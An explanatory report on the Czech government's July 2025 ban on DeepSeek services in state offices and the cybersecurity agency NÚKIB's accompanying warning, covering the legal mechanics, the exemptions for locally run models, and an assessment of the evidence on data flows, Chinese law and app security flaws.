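# The Czech government's July 2025 ban on DeepSeek in public administration

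## What was banned, and the background to the decision

On 9 July 2025 the Czech government banned its ministries and other state offices from using the services of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. Petr Fiala, then prime minister, announced the ban after that day's cabinet session. On 10 July the National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) published a formal warning about the same services.

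The ban, Government Resolution No. 537, stops state bodies from using DeepSeek's apps, websites and other online services on state-owned devices. The warning requires operators of regulated systems to rate DeepSeek's services as a "High" threat in their risk assessments. Regulated systems are information systems that Czech cybersecurity law protects because the state or an essential service depends on them. Neither measure covers DeepSeek models that an organisation runs on its own machines with no connection to DeepSeek's servers (NÚKIB, 2025).

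The first press reports were short and left that exemption out. Lopatka's one-sentence report for Reuters, *Czech government bans DeepSeek usage in public administration*, described a ban on "any services", which is about right. In *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025), the Associated Press wrote "any products", which is too broad because a downloaded model is also a DeepSeek product.

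NÚKIB's warning was published a day after the ban, but ministers had the agency's findings before the public did. NÚKIB's director, Lukáš Kintr, signed the warning on 9 July, and the cabinet decided on the agency's recommendation, as Bate reported for Czech public radio in *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*. This fits the Associated Press report that the government acted after a warning from NÚKIB. Prime Minister Fiala referred to "the NÚKIB analysis" when announcing the ban, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration* (2025). He said that DeepSeek keeps data on poorly protected servers in China and Russia, and that a Chinese company has to cooperate with the Chinese authorities. Expats.cz's *Czech government bans China's DeepSeek AI, warns of security risks* (2025) also reported these reasons.

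### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had earlier founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that chooses its trades with mathematical models and was DeepSeek's parent company at the time of the Czech decision. According to NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), High-Flyer was the largest fund of its kind in China. Later in 2023, DeepSeek released its first large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions, but few people outside the industry noticed.

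That changed with R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek presented it on 20 January 2025, according to the company's release notice, cited in *DeepSeek jako precedent* (Mach, 2025), an article in the Czech law journal *Právník*. R1 drew attention mainly because of its low cost. It seemed to challenge the best American models for a fraction of the money, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single trading session, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study of how regulators responded. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

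The model's actual cost is less clear. DeepSeek said it trained the model for $6 million on 2,048 graphics processors. Mach cites outside estimates that the company spent $1.6 billion on hardware and has 50,000 Nvidia processors, and treats the gap as a reason to distrust what the company tells regulators. But both sets of figures could be true, because DeepSeek's cover the training of one model and the outside estimates cover all of the company's hardware.

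DeepSeek launched its phone app worldwide on iOS and Android in January 2025, and it soon overtook ChatGPT in the App Store rankings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information*. Mach puts Android downloads at more than ten million within a month and estimates that over a million of those users were EU citizens. Officials could quickly install the app on their work phones, and anything they typed into it was sent to China.

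By November 2026, investors valued DeepSeek at about $91.7 billion, after a funding round that Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) called the largest venture financing of any Chinese AI firm. The company was then preparing for a possible Shanghai stock market listing in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

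DeepSeek's ownership has changed since the Czech ban of July 2025. In April 2026, The Information's *Deepseek* still listed High-Flyer as the owner and reported that DeepSeek was seeking outside money for the first time. The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reported that most of the new investors got no voting rights, but China's state-backed AI investment fund did. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom joined in the second round. These changes are relevant to any later review of the ban, because NÚKIB's case rested partly on the company's ties to the Chinese state.

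### Four ways to use a DeepSeek model

People can use a DeepSeek model through the phone app, the website or the API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its answers), or they can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The app, website and API are hosted services, meaning the model runs on servers that DeepSeek uses and the user's text is sent there.

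| Way of using the model | Where the user's text goes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | To servers in China, together with data about the phone | DeepSeek, companies with which it shares data, and Chinese authorities that demand access |
| Website | To servers in China, together with some data from the browser | The same parties as for the app |
| API | Through another company's program, then to servers in China | The company behind that program, and the same parties as for the app |
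| Downloaded weights, run locally | It stays on the machine or network that runs the model | Whoever runs that machine or network |

DeepSeek's hosted services send users' text to China. The company's own privacy policy says it stores requests and uploaded files on computers there, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Who can read the data is less certain. NÚKIB's warning names Huawei and China Mobile as companies whose servers receive data from the app, and says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has received some of it. The Chinese state's access depends on what Chinese law permits.

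The app can collect more information about the device than a website normally can, including the phone's model, language, time zone and name. On an iPhone, that name is often the owner's. Typed text takes the same path from the app and the website, so an office that deletes the app but still allows access to the website has not solved much.

The API is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose a ministry buys a translation tool from a Czech supplier, and the tool sends every document to DeepSeek's API. An official who pastes in a draft law would see only the supplier's logo. NÚKIB raised this problem in its warning, where it also counted at least 20 Chinese state-owned enterprises that had built DeepSeek's products into their systems. It listed Lenovo and Tencent too, as well as partnerships with almost twenty car companies, some of them joint ventures with Western brands. These figures show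 how widely the technology had spread by mid-2025, but not where the text goes, because a company can build DeepSeek into a product either through the API or by running its own copy of the model.

Anyone with strong enough hardware can run a copy of DeepSeek's main models because the company publishes their weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it answers. NÚKIB and the government call such models "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact because the public mainly receives the finished weights. Local deployment means running the model on one's own machines with no link to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek has continued to publish its weights, including those for a preview of V4 in April 2026. The Decoder described V4 as the largest open-weight model up to then. A model of that size needs a server room, so in most offices the IT department would have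 to set it up, rather than an employee working alone.

Another company can also download the weights and sell access to the model from its own servers, in Europe for instance. The user's text then leaves the user's machine, but it goes to that company and need not reach DeepSeek. Local deployment affects only who can read the user's text, and any political slant the model acquired in training remains in the downloaded copy.

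### NÚKIB and its earlier warnings

NÚKIB supervises cybersecurity for the Czech state and for companies that run essential services. Section 12(1) of the Cyber Security Act of 2014, which was in force in July 2025, required the agency to issue a warning whenever it learned of a threat. Operators of regulated systems then had to include the threat in their risk analyses and respond with suitable security measures, though they had some choice over which measures to use. In September 2025, NÚKIB issued a broader warning about technology that sends data to China or allows remote control from there, and said the warning was not "a direct ban" (NÚKIB, 2025).

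NÚKIB had first used this procedure against Chinese technology on 17 December 2018, when it warned network operators about Huawei and ZTE hardware and software, as Reuters reported in *Czech Cyber Watchdog Calls Huawei, ZTE Products A Security Threat*. According to *The Czech-Chinese dispute over Huawei and ZTE* (2019), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, about 160 public bodies and companies, including power plants, waterworks and telecoms firms, then had to assess the risk the equipment posed in their systems. NÚKIB's guidelines allowed them to remove it gradually, change their rules for dealing with suppliers, or keep it if their analysis justified that. The law set no deadline, but a body that neglected this duty risked a fine of up to 5 million crowns, then about €195,000.

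The Huawei warning had practical consequences because the Interior Ministry, the police headquarters, the State Office for Nuclear Safety and the energy company ČEZ all used Huawei technology. Ministries with open tenders also had to react, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber security centre warns against use of Huawei devices*. In that report, Aleš Špidla, of an institute for Czech cybersecurity managers, complained that procurement law took no account of security warnings. NÚKIB has since tried to address this concern in its guidance on the DeepSeek warning, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), which says public buyers may take a warning into account in a tender without breaking competition rules.

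The 2018 warning also caused a political row. President Miloš Zeman dismissed it, and the Chinese embassy called it untrue and damaging. Andrej Babiš, then prime minister, called an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, which stressed that ordinary owners of Huawei phones did not need to do anything. OSW thought the agency had taken the cabinet by surprise. In November 2026, the Czech government's website again listed Babiš as prime minister.

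Under the warning, operators could keep Huawei and ZTE equipment if they could justify it. The Associated Press wrote in 2025 that the Czech government "stopped using" the two companies' products in 2018 after the warning. That may be true of some offices, but the warning did not require it.

NÚKIB's *Warning* (2023), issued on 8 March 2023 under the same Section 12(1), concerned the use of TikTok on devices with access to regulated systems. It rated the threat "High", and operators again had to respond with security measures. The advice was blunter this time. NÚKIB's *The TikTok app poses a security threat* recommended that operators prohibit the app on every device with access to a regulated system, including private phones used for work. It also advised people in high political or public positions not to use TikTok at all.

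By July 2025, operators knew roughly what they would have to do after a NÚKIB warning. The DeepSeek warning has the same legal basis and rating as the TikTok warning, but it covers every online product of DeepSeek and its parent, subsidiary and affiliated companies rather than a single app. The government's role had changed more. In the Huawei case, ministers discussed the agency's guidelines three weeks after the warning came out, but they imposed their own ban on DeepSeek before the warning was public.

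### Timeline, January to July 2025

- 20 January: DeepSeek presents R1. The phone app reaches users worldwide the same month.
- 4 April: NÚKIB's count of foreign measures against DeepSeek, later printed in the warning, ends on this date. The agency was probably already preparing its case, three months before it published anything.
- 28 May: The Czech government publicly blames China for a cyberattack on its Foreign Ministry. In its report on the year, NÚKIB called this the first time the government had made such an attribution at national level.
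- 9 July: Kintr signs the warning. The cabinet approves Resolution No. 537, and Fiala announces the ban.
- 10 July: NÚKIB publishes the warning, which takes effect at once for operators of regulated systems, and issues guidance on how to apply it.
- 15 July: In Masaryk University's *Warning* (2025), the Brno university's security team advises against using DeepSeek's products for work or in private. It describes NÚKIB's warning as a precaution and not a response to a specific incident.

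## How the ban and the warning work

The resolution and the warning describe DeepSeek's services in almost the same words, but state offices must comply with the resolution, while operators covered by the warning decide for themselves how to respond.

### The resolution

The cabinet addressed Resolution No. 537 to cabinet members, ministries and other central administrative authorities. According to NÚKIB's summary, they have to ensure that the offices below them do not use DeepSeek's services in their official duties, so a ministry is responsible for its subordinate agencies as well as itself. The summary does not mention regional or municipal authorities, courts or parliament. A city hall that runs a regulated system would presumably follow the warning.

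The ban applies to any state-owned device. It covers DeepSeek's app, website and API, as well as services from its predecessors, successors, parent, subsidiaries and affiliates. This wording prevents the company from avoiding the ban by moving the app to a sister firm, but it leaves offices to work out which companies are covered. The warning uses the same wording, and in it NÚKIB names only one related company, High-Flyer, which was DeepSeek's parent at the time. The warning also does not define "affiliated", so it is unclear whether the investors who bought into DeepSeek in 2026 count.

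Offices had 30 days to comply, a deadline that comes from the government's Rules of Procedure. If the count began on the day of the decision, the period ended on 8 August 2025.

NÚKIB issued separate guidance for offices under the resolution and operators under the warning, but the methods in the operators' guidance would work just as well in a ministry. The first step is to ask staff whether they have installed or opened DeepSeek. The IT department can then check their answers against logs and DNS queries, the look-ups a device makes to find a website's address. Antivirus software can flag the app even though it is not a virus, and software for managing phones and computers can uninstall it remotely.

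To keep the services out afterwards, NÚKIB recommends a written internal rule, filters that block DeepSeek's domains and IP addresses, and settings that let staff install only approved apps. Filters on the office network can't block DeepSeek on a phone using mobile data, so phones need their own management software.

### The warning

A warning is a legal declaration that something is a threat. It imposes no specific duty by itself, as NÚKIB's *Protiopatření podle nového zákona o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2025) explains. NÚKIB issued the DeepSeek warning under Section 12(1) of Act No. 181/2014, but the duty came from Decree No. 82/2018 on security measures, which at the time required operators to take such warnings into account when managing risk.

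Under the decree, operators manage risk in a fixed order. An operator first lists the assets it has to protect, such as a patient database or a control system, and rates how much harm a breach of each would do. It then identifies the threats to those assets and the weaknesses a threat could exploit. Together these ratings give a level of risk, which determines the protective measures the operator needs.

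The warning requires operators to rate the threat from DeepSeek's services as "High", which the decree defines as "likely to very likely". Operators that use a different scale have to choose an equivalent score. They still judge for themselves how valuable and how exposed their systems are, and how much risk they can accept, so two operators can lawfully reach different results. A hospital whose doctors open patient records on their phones would have good reason to block DeepSeek on all of those phones. A waterworks that runs its pumps on a closed network, with no phones or internet access, might have little to do beyond recording the threat and explaining its reasoning.

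NÚKIB has not always kept this distinction clear. Its guidance for operators suggests telling staff that they must not use DeepSeek "in accordance with this order", although the warning contains no such order. The agency may have copied the wording from its guidance for ministries. Its annual cybersecurity report, *Zpráva o stavu kybernetické bezpečnosti České republiky 2025* (2026), also summarises the warning as advice that the products "should not" be on devices with access to regulated systems. That fairly describes what NÚKIB wants, but the law gives operators more discretion.

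The report counts about 950 systems that the warning could reach: 134 systems of critical information infrastructure, 183 information systems of essential services and 635 "important information systems". Many of the important information systems belong to public authorities, so the resolution governs some of the 950 instead of the warning.

The warning concerns devices that access these systems, which NÚKIB stresses often include mobile phones. NÚKIB also recommends protecting other devices belonging to strategically important people in these organisations, because an attacker could use information from a manager's phone for blackmail.

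Operators also have to apply the results when dealing with suppliers. Section 4(4) of the 2014 act required them to consider their security needs when choosing a supplier and to write those needs into the contract. Providers of digital services came under separate EU rules, and NÚKIB advised them to consider the warning in their risk analyses. The warning imposed no duty, even indirectly, on anyone whom the act did not require to take security measures.

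According to NÚKIB's guidance, the resolution has higher legal force, and the warning and its duties do not apply to public authorities under the resolution, even a ministry that runs regulated systems. This makes sense for a ministry's own computers, since nobody needs to assess the risk of a service they are banned from using. But it could leave a gap for private phones. The warning covers any device that accesses a regulated system, whoever owns it, while NÚKIB's summary limits the resolution to state-owned devices. If an official reads work email on a private phone, the ministry would have to rely on its general security rules to keep DeepSeek off that phone.

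### The exemptions

The warning exempts security testing, research and analysis of DeepSeek's products. A university laboratory can therefore install the app on a test phone and record the data it sends. NÚKIB's summary of the resolution lists only one exemption, for local deployment, so a ministry's security team would need to check the resolution's full text before running the same test.

Both measures exempt local deployment of an open-source model if its "entire source code" is publicly available and open to analysis. The model must also be unable to communicate with servers that DeepSeek or its related companies use.

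The condition about source code is hard to apply to DeepSeek's models. The company publishes the weights of its main models, code for running them and technical papers, but not the training data or the complete code that produced the models. The weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because an expert can test how a model behaves but cannot read its weights like a program. If "entire source code" means everything needed to rebuild and inspect a model, no major DeepSeek model meets the condition.

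A looser reading requires only that the weights and the code that runs them be public. NÚKIB probably meant this, because both exemptions refer specifically to DeepSeek's models and would otherwise exempt almost nothing. The guidance repeats the phrase without defining it, and the agency's English summary of the warning omits the word "entire". An office that relied on the looser reading would have a reasonable case but would be wise to get NÚKIB's view in writing.

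The condition about communication is easier to apply. The model must be unable to reach DeepSeek's servers, even if it normally wouldn't contact them. Masaryk University's security team pointed out that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless someone blocks them. These requests would come from the program that runs the model, since the weights alone cannot send them. An isolated network or a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic prevents this.

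Neither exemption clearly covers a DeepSeek model that another company hosts, for example in a German data centre. The ban on services "provided by" DeepSeek may not apply, because the other company provides the service. But the model is DeepSeek's product, and renting it in someone else's data centre does not really count as local deployment. A cautious office would treat it as prohibited until NÚKIB said otherwise.

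### Five cases

A ministry clerk may not install DeepSeek's app or open its website on a work phone. This seems to include private use in the evening, because the ban applies to any state-owned device. It is less clear whether the ban covers a clerk who uses DeepSeek on a private laptop to summarise a ministry document, which would also send the document's text to China. In its summary, NÚKIB describes a ban on using the services in official duties, which would cover this case, but then says that the ban applies to state-owned devices, which would exclude it.

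A ministry could download a DeepSeek model and let clerks use it for drafting or translation without breaching the resolution, provided that the model meets the source-code condition and runs on an isolated server with no connection to DeepSeek. The IT department would have to keep the server isolated through every software update, because opening the firewall even briefly to fetch a new version could remove the basis for the exemption.

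A power company's duties under the warning depend on which of its systems the law regulates. If its grid control system is regulated, the company has to rate DeepSeek's services as a "High" threat in that system's risk analysis and respond to the result. If engineers reach the system from their laptops, the obvious response would be to block the services on those laptops. The warning does not cover a marketing department laptop with no access to a regulated system, though the company may find one rule for everybody easier to enforce.

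A supplier's program that calls DeepSeek's API in the background, like the translation tool described earlier, is harder to deal with. Both measures cover the API, but monitoring the office network helps only if the program contacts DeepSeek directly from the office's computers. If the supplier's own server makes the call, the office's logs show only a connection to the supplier.

The customer therefore has to ask the supplier which AI services it uses. A ministry needs the answer to comply with the ban, and an operator needs it for its risk analysis. Both can require the supplier to disclose those services and to give notice before changing them. The supplier has no duty under either measure unless it runs regulated systems of its own, so a contract is the main way to bind it.

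Private citizens may still use DeepSeek, and neither measure requires app stores to remove the app or internet providers to block the website. NÚKIB advises the public to check what access the products request and what data they collect. It also gives non-binding advice to people in high political, public or decision-making positions. It recommends in the warning that they consider restricting or stopping their use of the products, but in its press summary it advises them not to use the products at all.

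### What followed

Universities reacted within days. Charles University's *Warning relating to the use of certain "DeepSeek" products* (2025), dated 11 July, banned the services for work on work devices and on any personal device connected to the university's network. The government's ban covers only state-owned devices. The university's Faculty of Science passed the rule on to its staff. The university kept the exemptions for research and local deployment but left out the risk analysis that the national warning calls for, at least in its notice to users.

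Masaryk University recommended Microsoft Copilot over DeepSeek but did not ban DeepSeek. Staff and students could already use Copilot under a contract that covers data processing. UJEP, a public university in Ústí nad Labem, repeated NÚKIB's concerns about Chinese law, data storage in China and the app's weak encryption (UJEP, 2025).

NÚKIB's broader warning of 3 September 2025 concerns the transfer of system and user data to China, Hong Kong or Macau, and the remote administration of technical equipment from there. NÚKIB (2025) gave internet-connected cameras, solar inverters, smart meters, medical technology, electric cars and large language models as examples. The agency again rated the threat "High", the third of four levels.

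For DeepSeek's hosted services, the September warning partly duplicates the July one, but it closes some gaps. An operator no longer needs to trace DeepSeek's affiliates if it can see that data goes to China. The warning's operative text (NÚKIB, 2025) also covers data sent to organisations based in China, Hong Kong or Macau, so moving the servers to Europe would not by itself exempt a Chinese company's service. The warning also applies to other Chinese chatbots that send data to China, but not to a downloaded model on an isolated server, which sends no data anywhere.

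NÚKIB's accompanying guidance, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 3. září 2025* (2025), is also more useful for finding a hidden API. It warns that an operator's list of assets may not show where data goes, and recommends reading supplier contracts, searching public sources and checking network traffic. It specifically mentions cloud services inside a supplier's product.

A new Cyber Security Act, No. 264/2025, replaced the 2014 act on 1 November 2025. It kept the earlier warnings in force but changed who has to act on them. It divides regulated organisations into those with higher and those with lower obligations. Those with higher obligations must still include warnings in their risk management. For those with lower obligations this is mostly voluntary, although NÚKIB says they may have to take a warning into account in their supplier contracts.

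NÚKIB expected the new act to cover more than 6,000 organisations. Newly regulated organisations with higher obligations have a year to take existing warnings into account. None of these periods could end before November 2026, so some organisations were probably still preparing to respond to the DeepSeek warning more than a year after its publication.

The act also gives NÚKIB and the government stronger tools. NÚKIB can issue a "reactive countermeasure", which orders specific steps in response to an incident or to prevent one, and can prohibit the use of certain equipment until an organisation fixes its faults. NÚKIB could already issue such orders under the old act, and its earlier orders remain binding. It issued none in 2025. A separate procedure for vetting suppliers to the most critical services could not operate when NÚKIB wrote its report on 2025, because ministries had not agreed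 on two regulations it needs.

### Status in late 2026

The warning almost certainly still stands. The new act preserved it, and NÚKIB's *Poskytnutí odkazu na zveřejněnou informaci* (2026), a reply of 25 June 2026 to a freedom-of-information request, says that the agency's warnings remain available on its official notice board. The letter names the Huawei warning and the September 2025 warning but refers to the rest only as "the others", so it supports the conclusion about DeepSeek but does not prove it on its own.

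The resolution's status is less certain because the government has changed. Fiala's party, ODS, was in opposition by April 2026, when its "shadow government" called for faster use of AI in public administration (ODS, 2026). Babiš's government has shown some continuity on DeepSeek. *Český stát loni zaznamenal dva velmi významné kyberútoky* (Sedlák, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved NÚKIB's report on 2025, which presents both of that year's warnings as important steps. Approving the report does not amount to reaffirming the ban, but NÚKIB's summary gives the resolution no end date, so it should remain in force unless a later cabinet repeals or replaces it.

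NÚKIB's report contains no figures on compliance with either measure, though it is the most obvious place for them. It does not show how many offices found DeepSeek on their devices, how many met the 30-day deadline or how operators responded to the warning. NÚKIB sent organisations a 63-question questionnaire for the report, and 425 replied, 338 of them regulated under the 2014 act. The published results include nothing on DeepSeek.

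NÚKIB's 22 inspections and audits in 2025 give some reason for doubt. The most serious faults included unsystematic or overly narrow risk analyses, major weaknesses in supplier management, and security systems that left out relevant assets. NÚKIB does not say how many organisations had each fault, and the inspections were not about DeepSeek. But the warning depends on these procedures, and an operator that does not know what its suppliers' software connects to cannot properly assess the risk from DeepSeek's API.

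## NÚKIB's reasons and how well they hold up

NÚKIB's main argument is that DeepSeek collects what its users type and stores it in China, where the law can compel the company to hand it over. It also says that the Chinese state has influence over the company even without using the law, and that China has already spied on the Czech state. The agency therefore considers it "highly likely" that China will use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work.

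| Step | Paragraphs of the warning | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek collects users' text and stores it in China | 17, 20, 27, 28 | Privacy policy, technical tests, information from partner agencies | Mostly, but not every claim about who receives the data |
| Chinese law can compel the company to hand it over | 5–7 | Published laws | The wording, but not how often the state uses it |
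| The state has influence over the company | 8–12 | Facts about the founder and the parent fund, information from partners | Many of the facts, though they prove little |
| China spies on the Czech state | 13 | Attribution by four Czech agencies | Only that the agencies reached this conclusion |
| China will use DeepSeek for intelligence | 14 | Inference from the other steps | No |

In paragraph 30, NÚKIB attributes the "High" rating mainly to the data DeepSeek collects, its weak security and the Chinese legal environment. It reasonably leaves out the company's political connections, which are the weakest part of the case.

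### What DeepSeek collects and who receives it

DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores user data in China, which largely settles the first step. NÚKIB adds that the app "almost certainly" collects everything a user types, and that DeepSeek does not state how long it keeps the data. DeepSeek's December 2024 policy also covered the rhythm of a user's keystrokes, but the February 2025 version no longer mentioned this.

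The evidence about other recipients of the data is uneven. NÚKIB cites only "available information" for Huawei and China Mobile, but for ByteDance it also has its own internal analysis. The claim about Russia comes from a single unnamed partner, which told the agency that the app sends data to servers there run by Zhejiang Taobao Network, a Chinese company. Fiala's remark about servers in Russia is probably based on this claim.

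Outsiders can check part of the ByteDance claim. NowSecure (2025), an American firm that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app and found that it sent device data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, NowSecure could not tell whether ByteDance was only renting out computing services or the data sharing went further. One of the Volcengine addresses led to a server in the United States registered to an American telecoms company. Traffic tests like these cannot show where data goes after it reaches the first server.

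Device data can be more sensitive than it seems, because it can show whose draft law was entered into DeepSeek. In NowSecure's example, two people ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student writing a paper, while the other has a new iPad connected to FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and looks like someone worth spying on.

### What Chinese law requires

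Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. DeepSeek therefore could not warn a Czech ministry about a demand for the ministry's data. NÚKIB also cites the 2015 National Security Law, which contains a general duty to assist the authorities, and the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, which can require companies to provide information on foreign clients suspected of spying.

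Lawyers disagree about how far the duty in Article 7 reaches. On a narrow reading, it requires cooperation only in accordance with the law, so the intelligence services have no unlimited right to a company's data. On a broad reading, this limit means little in practice because a company has no independent court in which to enforce it. NÚKIB makes a similar point about the Counter-Espionage Law, which it says lets the authorities treat a wide range of activities as espionage without independent judicial review.

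Whether Beijing can also command Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is disputed, but this matters less here because DeepSeek is in Hangzhou and stores its users' data in China. NÚKIB's case depends on companies having no effective way to refuse China's demands for data, together with China's record of spying on the Czech Republic. The power to demand data does not by itself make a service unsafe, since other countries' agencies have it too.

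According to NÚKIB, the 2021 vulnerability-reporting rules require a technology manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability (a fault an attacker could exploit) to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry passes the report to recipients including the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The manufacturer may not disclose the vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals.

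DeepSeek might find a fault in its Android app that lets an attacker read messages. If the rules apply as NÚKIB describes them, Chinese intelligence could learn of the fault while Czech users still had the faulty version on their phones, and use it to read their messages without requesting data from DeepSeek. The rules are public, but NÚKIB gives no example of Chinese intelligence using a reported fault in a DeepSeek product.

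### The company's ties to the state

NÚKIB presents several facts as signs of "deeper ties" between DeepSeek and the Chinese government. Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium hosted by Li Qiang, the premier. High-Flyer and DeepSeek have offices in technology districts, including a Hangzhou corridor that the state subsidises. High-Flyer was a "national high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023.

These facts would fit almost any successful Chinese technology company. A premier who wants to discuss AI would invite the founder of the country's best-known AI start-up, and the invitation does not show that Liang takes instructions. The link to military research is weaker still. NÚKIB writes that Liang was "probably" involved in research on dual-use (civilian and military) technology through a university professor, Xiang Qiyu. Xiang has published on autonomous vehicles in battle zones.

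The points about control are more serious, but they apply to Chinese firms generally. Chinese company law requires firms to host a Communist Party organisation, and the state can influence formally private firms through "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. NÚKIB does not claim that the state held such a stake in DeepSeek. It writes that nobody can manage a hedge fund in China without the party's approval and control, but it cites no rule for this.

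The evidence of state ties has become stronger since then, because a state-backed fund bought a stake with voting rights in 2026. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese firms of copying American models on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The alleged method was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Government awareness of the copying would not show that the government directed it, and taking a competitor's answers is different from giving users' data to a government.

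The argument can do without most of this. If the law binds a company with no political friends at all, it binds DeepSeek too.

### APT31 and the step to "highly likely"

APT31 is a hacking group that the Czech authorities link to China's Ministry of State Security. NÚKIB writes in the warning that the group has been attacking one of the Czech Foreign Ministry's unclassified networks since 2022. NÚKIB, Military Intelligence, the Office for Foreign Relations and Information and the Security Information Service analysed the campaign and concluded that China was behind it. The warning does not include their technical evidence, so outsiders have to trust them. But the four bodies put their names to the conclusion, unlike the foreign partners cited elsewhere.

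The APT31 case is good evidence that China wants information from the Czech state and is prepared to spend years trying to get it. That includes unclassified material, which is what an official would be most likely to paste into a chatbot. But APT31 broke into the network, and NÚKIB does not suggest that a Chinese company helped by handing over its customers' data.

The evidence shows that China has a motive and a means, and NÚKIB infers that China will use DeepSeek for spying. The agency names no case in which Chinese intelligence obtained foreign users' data from an AI company. Such a case would have helped to justify "highly likely". NÚKIB may have better evidence than it can publish, since the warning also draws on classified information. From the public evidence, it is easier to defend the more modest claim that China could use DeepSeek for spying and the Czech authorities would probably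 not notice. That risk may be enough reason for a ministry to choose a different chatbot.

### Faults in the app and the database

NÚKIB's paragraphs on the iPhone app closely match NowSecure's report of 6 February 2025, although the agency credits only unnamed partners. NowSecure found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple feature that stops apps from sending data without encryption. The app sent some registration and device data unencrypted, including the phone's language and operating system. Anyone with access to a network along the way could read or change this data.

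In NowSecure's list of the addresses the app contacted, the two for device registration begin with "http", which is unencrypted, while the one for chats begins with "https", which indicates an encrypted connection. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi could therefore have learned something about the phone, but probably not what its owner was asking.

The app also used 3DES, an outdated cipher that applies a 1970s method three times. The key was written into the app's code, so every copy contained the same key and anyone who took the app apart could find it. It also reused its initialisation vector, a value that should change each time so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results. In one case, NowSecure traced what this encryption protected and found a user ID generated by the app. This is poor practice, but much less serious than weak encryption of people's conversations would be.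 The firm also recovered a username and password from the phone's stored data, but an attacker would normally need the unlocked phone to do this.

NÚKIB describes faults in the Android app that could expose more. The app did not properly check the certificates that prove a server's identity, so an attacker on public Wi-Fi could pose as DeepSeek's server and intercept passwords and messages. Other weaknesses let a malicious app show a fake login screen or place invisible buttons over real ones. NÚKIB credits its own analysis for one finding, that the app was poor at detecting phones whose built-in protections had been removed. A security laboratory with the same version of the app could repeat these tests, but the warning gives no version number.

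The worst confirmed leak was on DeepSeek's own servers. In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, checked about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that needed no password. It held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. An outsider could have taken full control of the database. Wiz viewed its contents but did not try more intrusive commands.

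NÚKIB does not mention that DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. It is less clear whether DeepSeek fixed the faults in its apps. NÚKIB described them in the present tense in July, five months after NowSecure's report, but it gave no test date, so this does not prove that they were still there. Anyone reviewing the ban in late 2026 would need to test the current versions.

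All this is evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that DeepSeek deliberately gave data to the Chinese state. If the state could get data by asking the company, it would have little need for an open database. NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, told KrebsOnSecurity that the lapses might come from company culture, an official mandate or a conscious choice. A ministry still has reason to avoid an app that leaks data, regardless of who obtains it.

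### Objections and replies

NÚKIB did not show that any Czech data had been misused. This is a fair objection to the phrase "highly likely", but a weaker one to the ban, because Chinese officials could read a Czech document on a server in Hangzhou without leaving a trace in Prague, and proof might never appear. The same reasoning could justify banning almost any foreign service, so it needs some limit. The limits here are China's record of espionage against the Czech state and the small disruption the ban causes, since officials can use other chatbots.

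NÚKIB also counts ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek, and treats their variety as a sign that they identified the risk objectively. Their agreement is weaker evidence, though, if they relied on the same research and the same Chinese laws. At least Italy and Taiwan acted independently of NowSecure's report, since KrebsOnSecurity noted on the day it was published that both had already imposed bans. South Korea's finding on transfers to ByteDance is stronger evidence than another government's general concern, because it adds a fact. The list supports NÚKIB's case where a government investigated for itself, and otherwise mainly shows that the concern was common.

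Censorship is a separate harm from spying. NÚKIB seems to agree, since it introduces the subject as "beyond the justification for this warning". Its examples are DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the events in Tiananmen Square and its repetition of the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. But NÚKIB ends the same paragraph by claiming that this demonstrates the state's influence and control over DeepSeek, which makes censorship part of the main argument again. The censorship is some evidence that the company obeys Chinese rules on content, but it does not show that the company passes on users' data.

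DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the warning from Martin, who reported on it for The Record.

### Is it sound to exempt downloaded models?

Self-hosting a downloaded DeepSeek model removes the threat NÚKIB describes, because DeepSeek receives no data that it could hand over. It also avoids the problems with the faulty phone app and the exposed database, and NowSecure suggested it as an alternative to the app. But a downloaded model can still give slanted answers, write unsafe code or follow an attacker's instructions. Several groups have tested for these problems.

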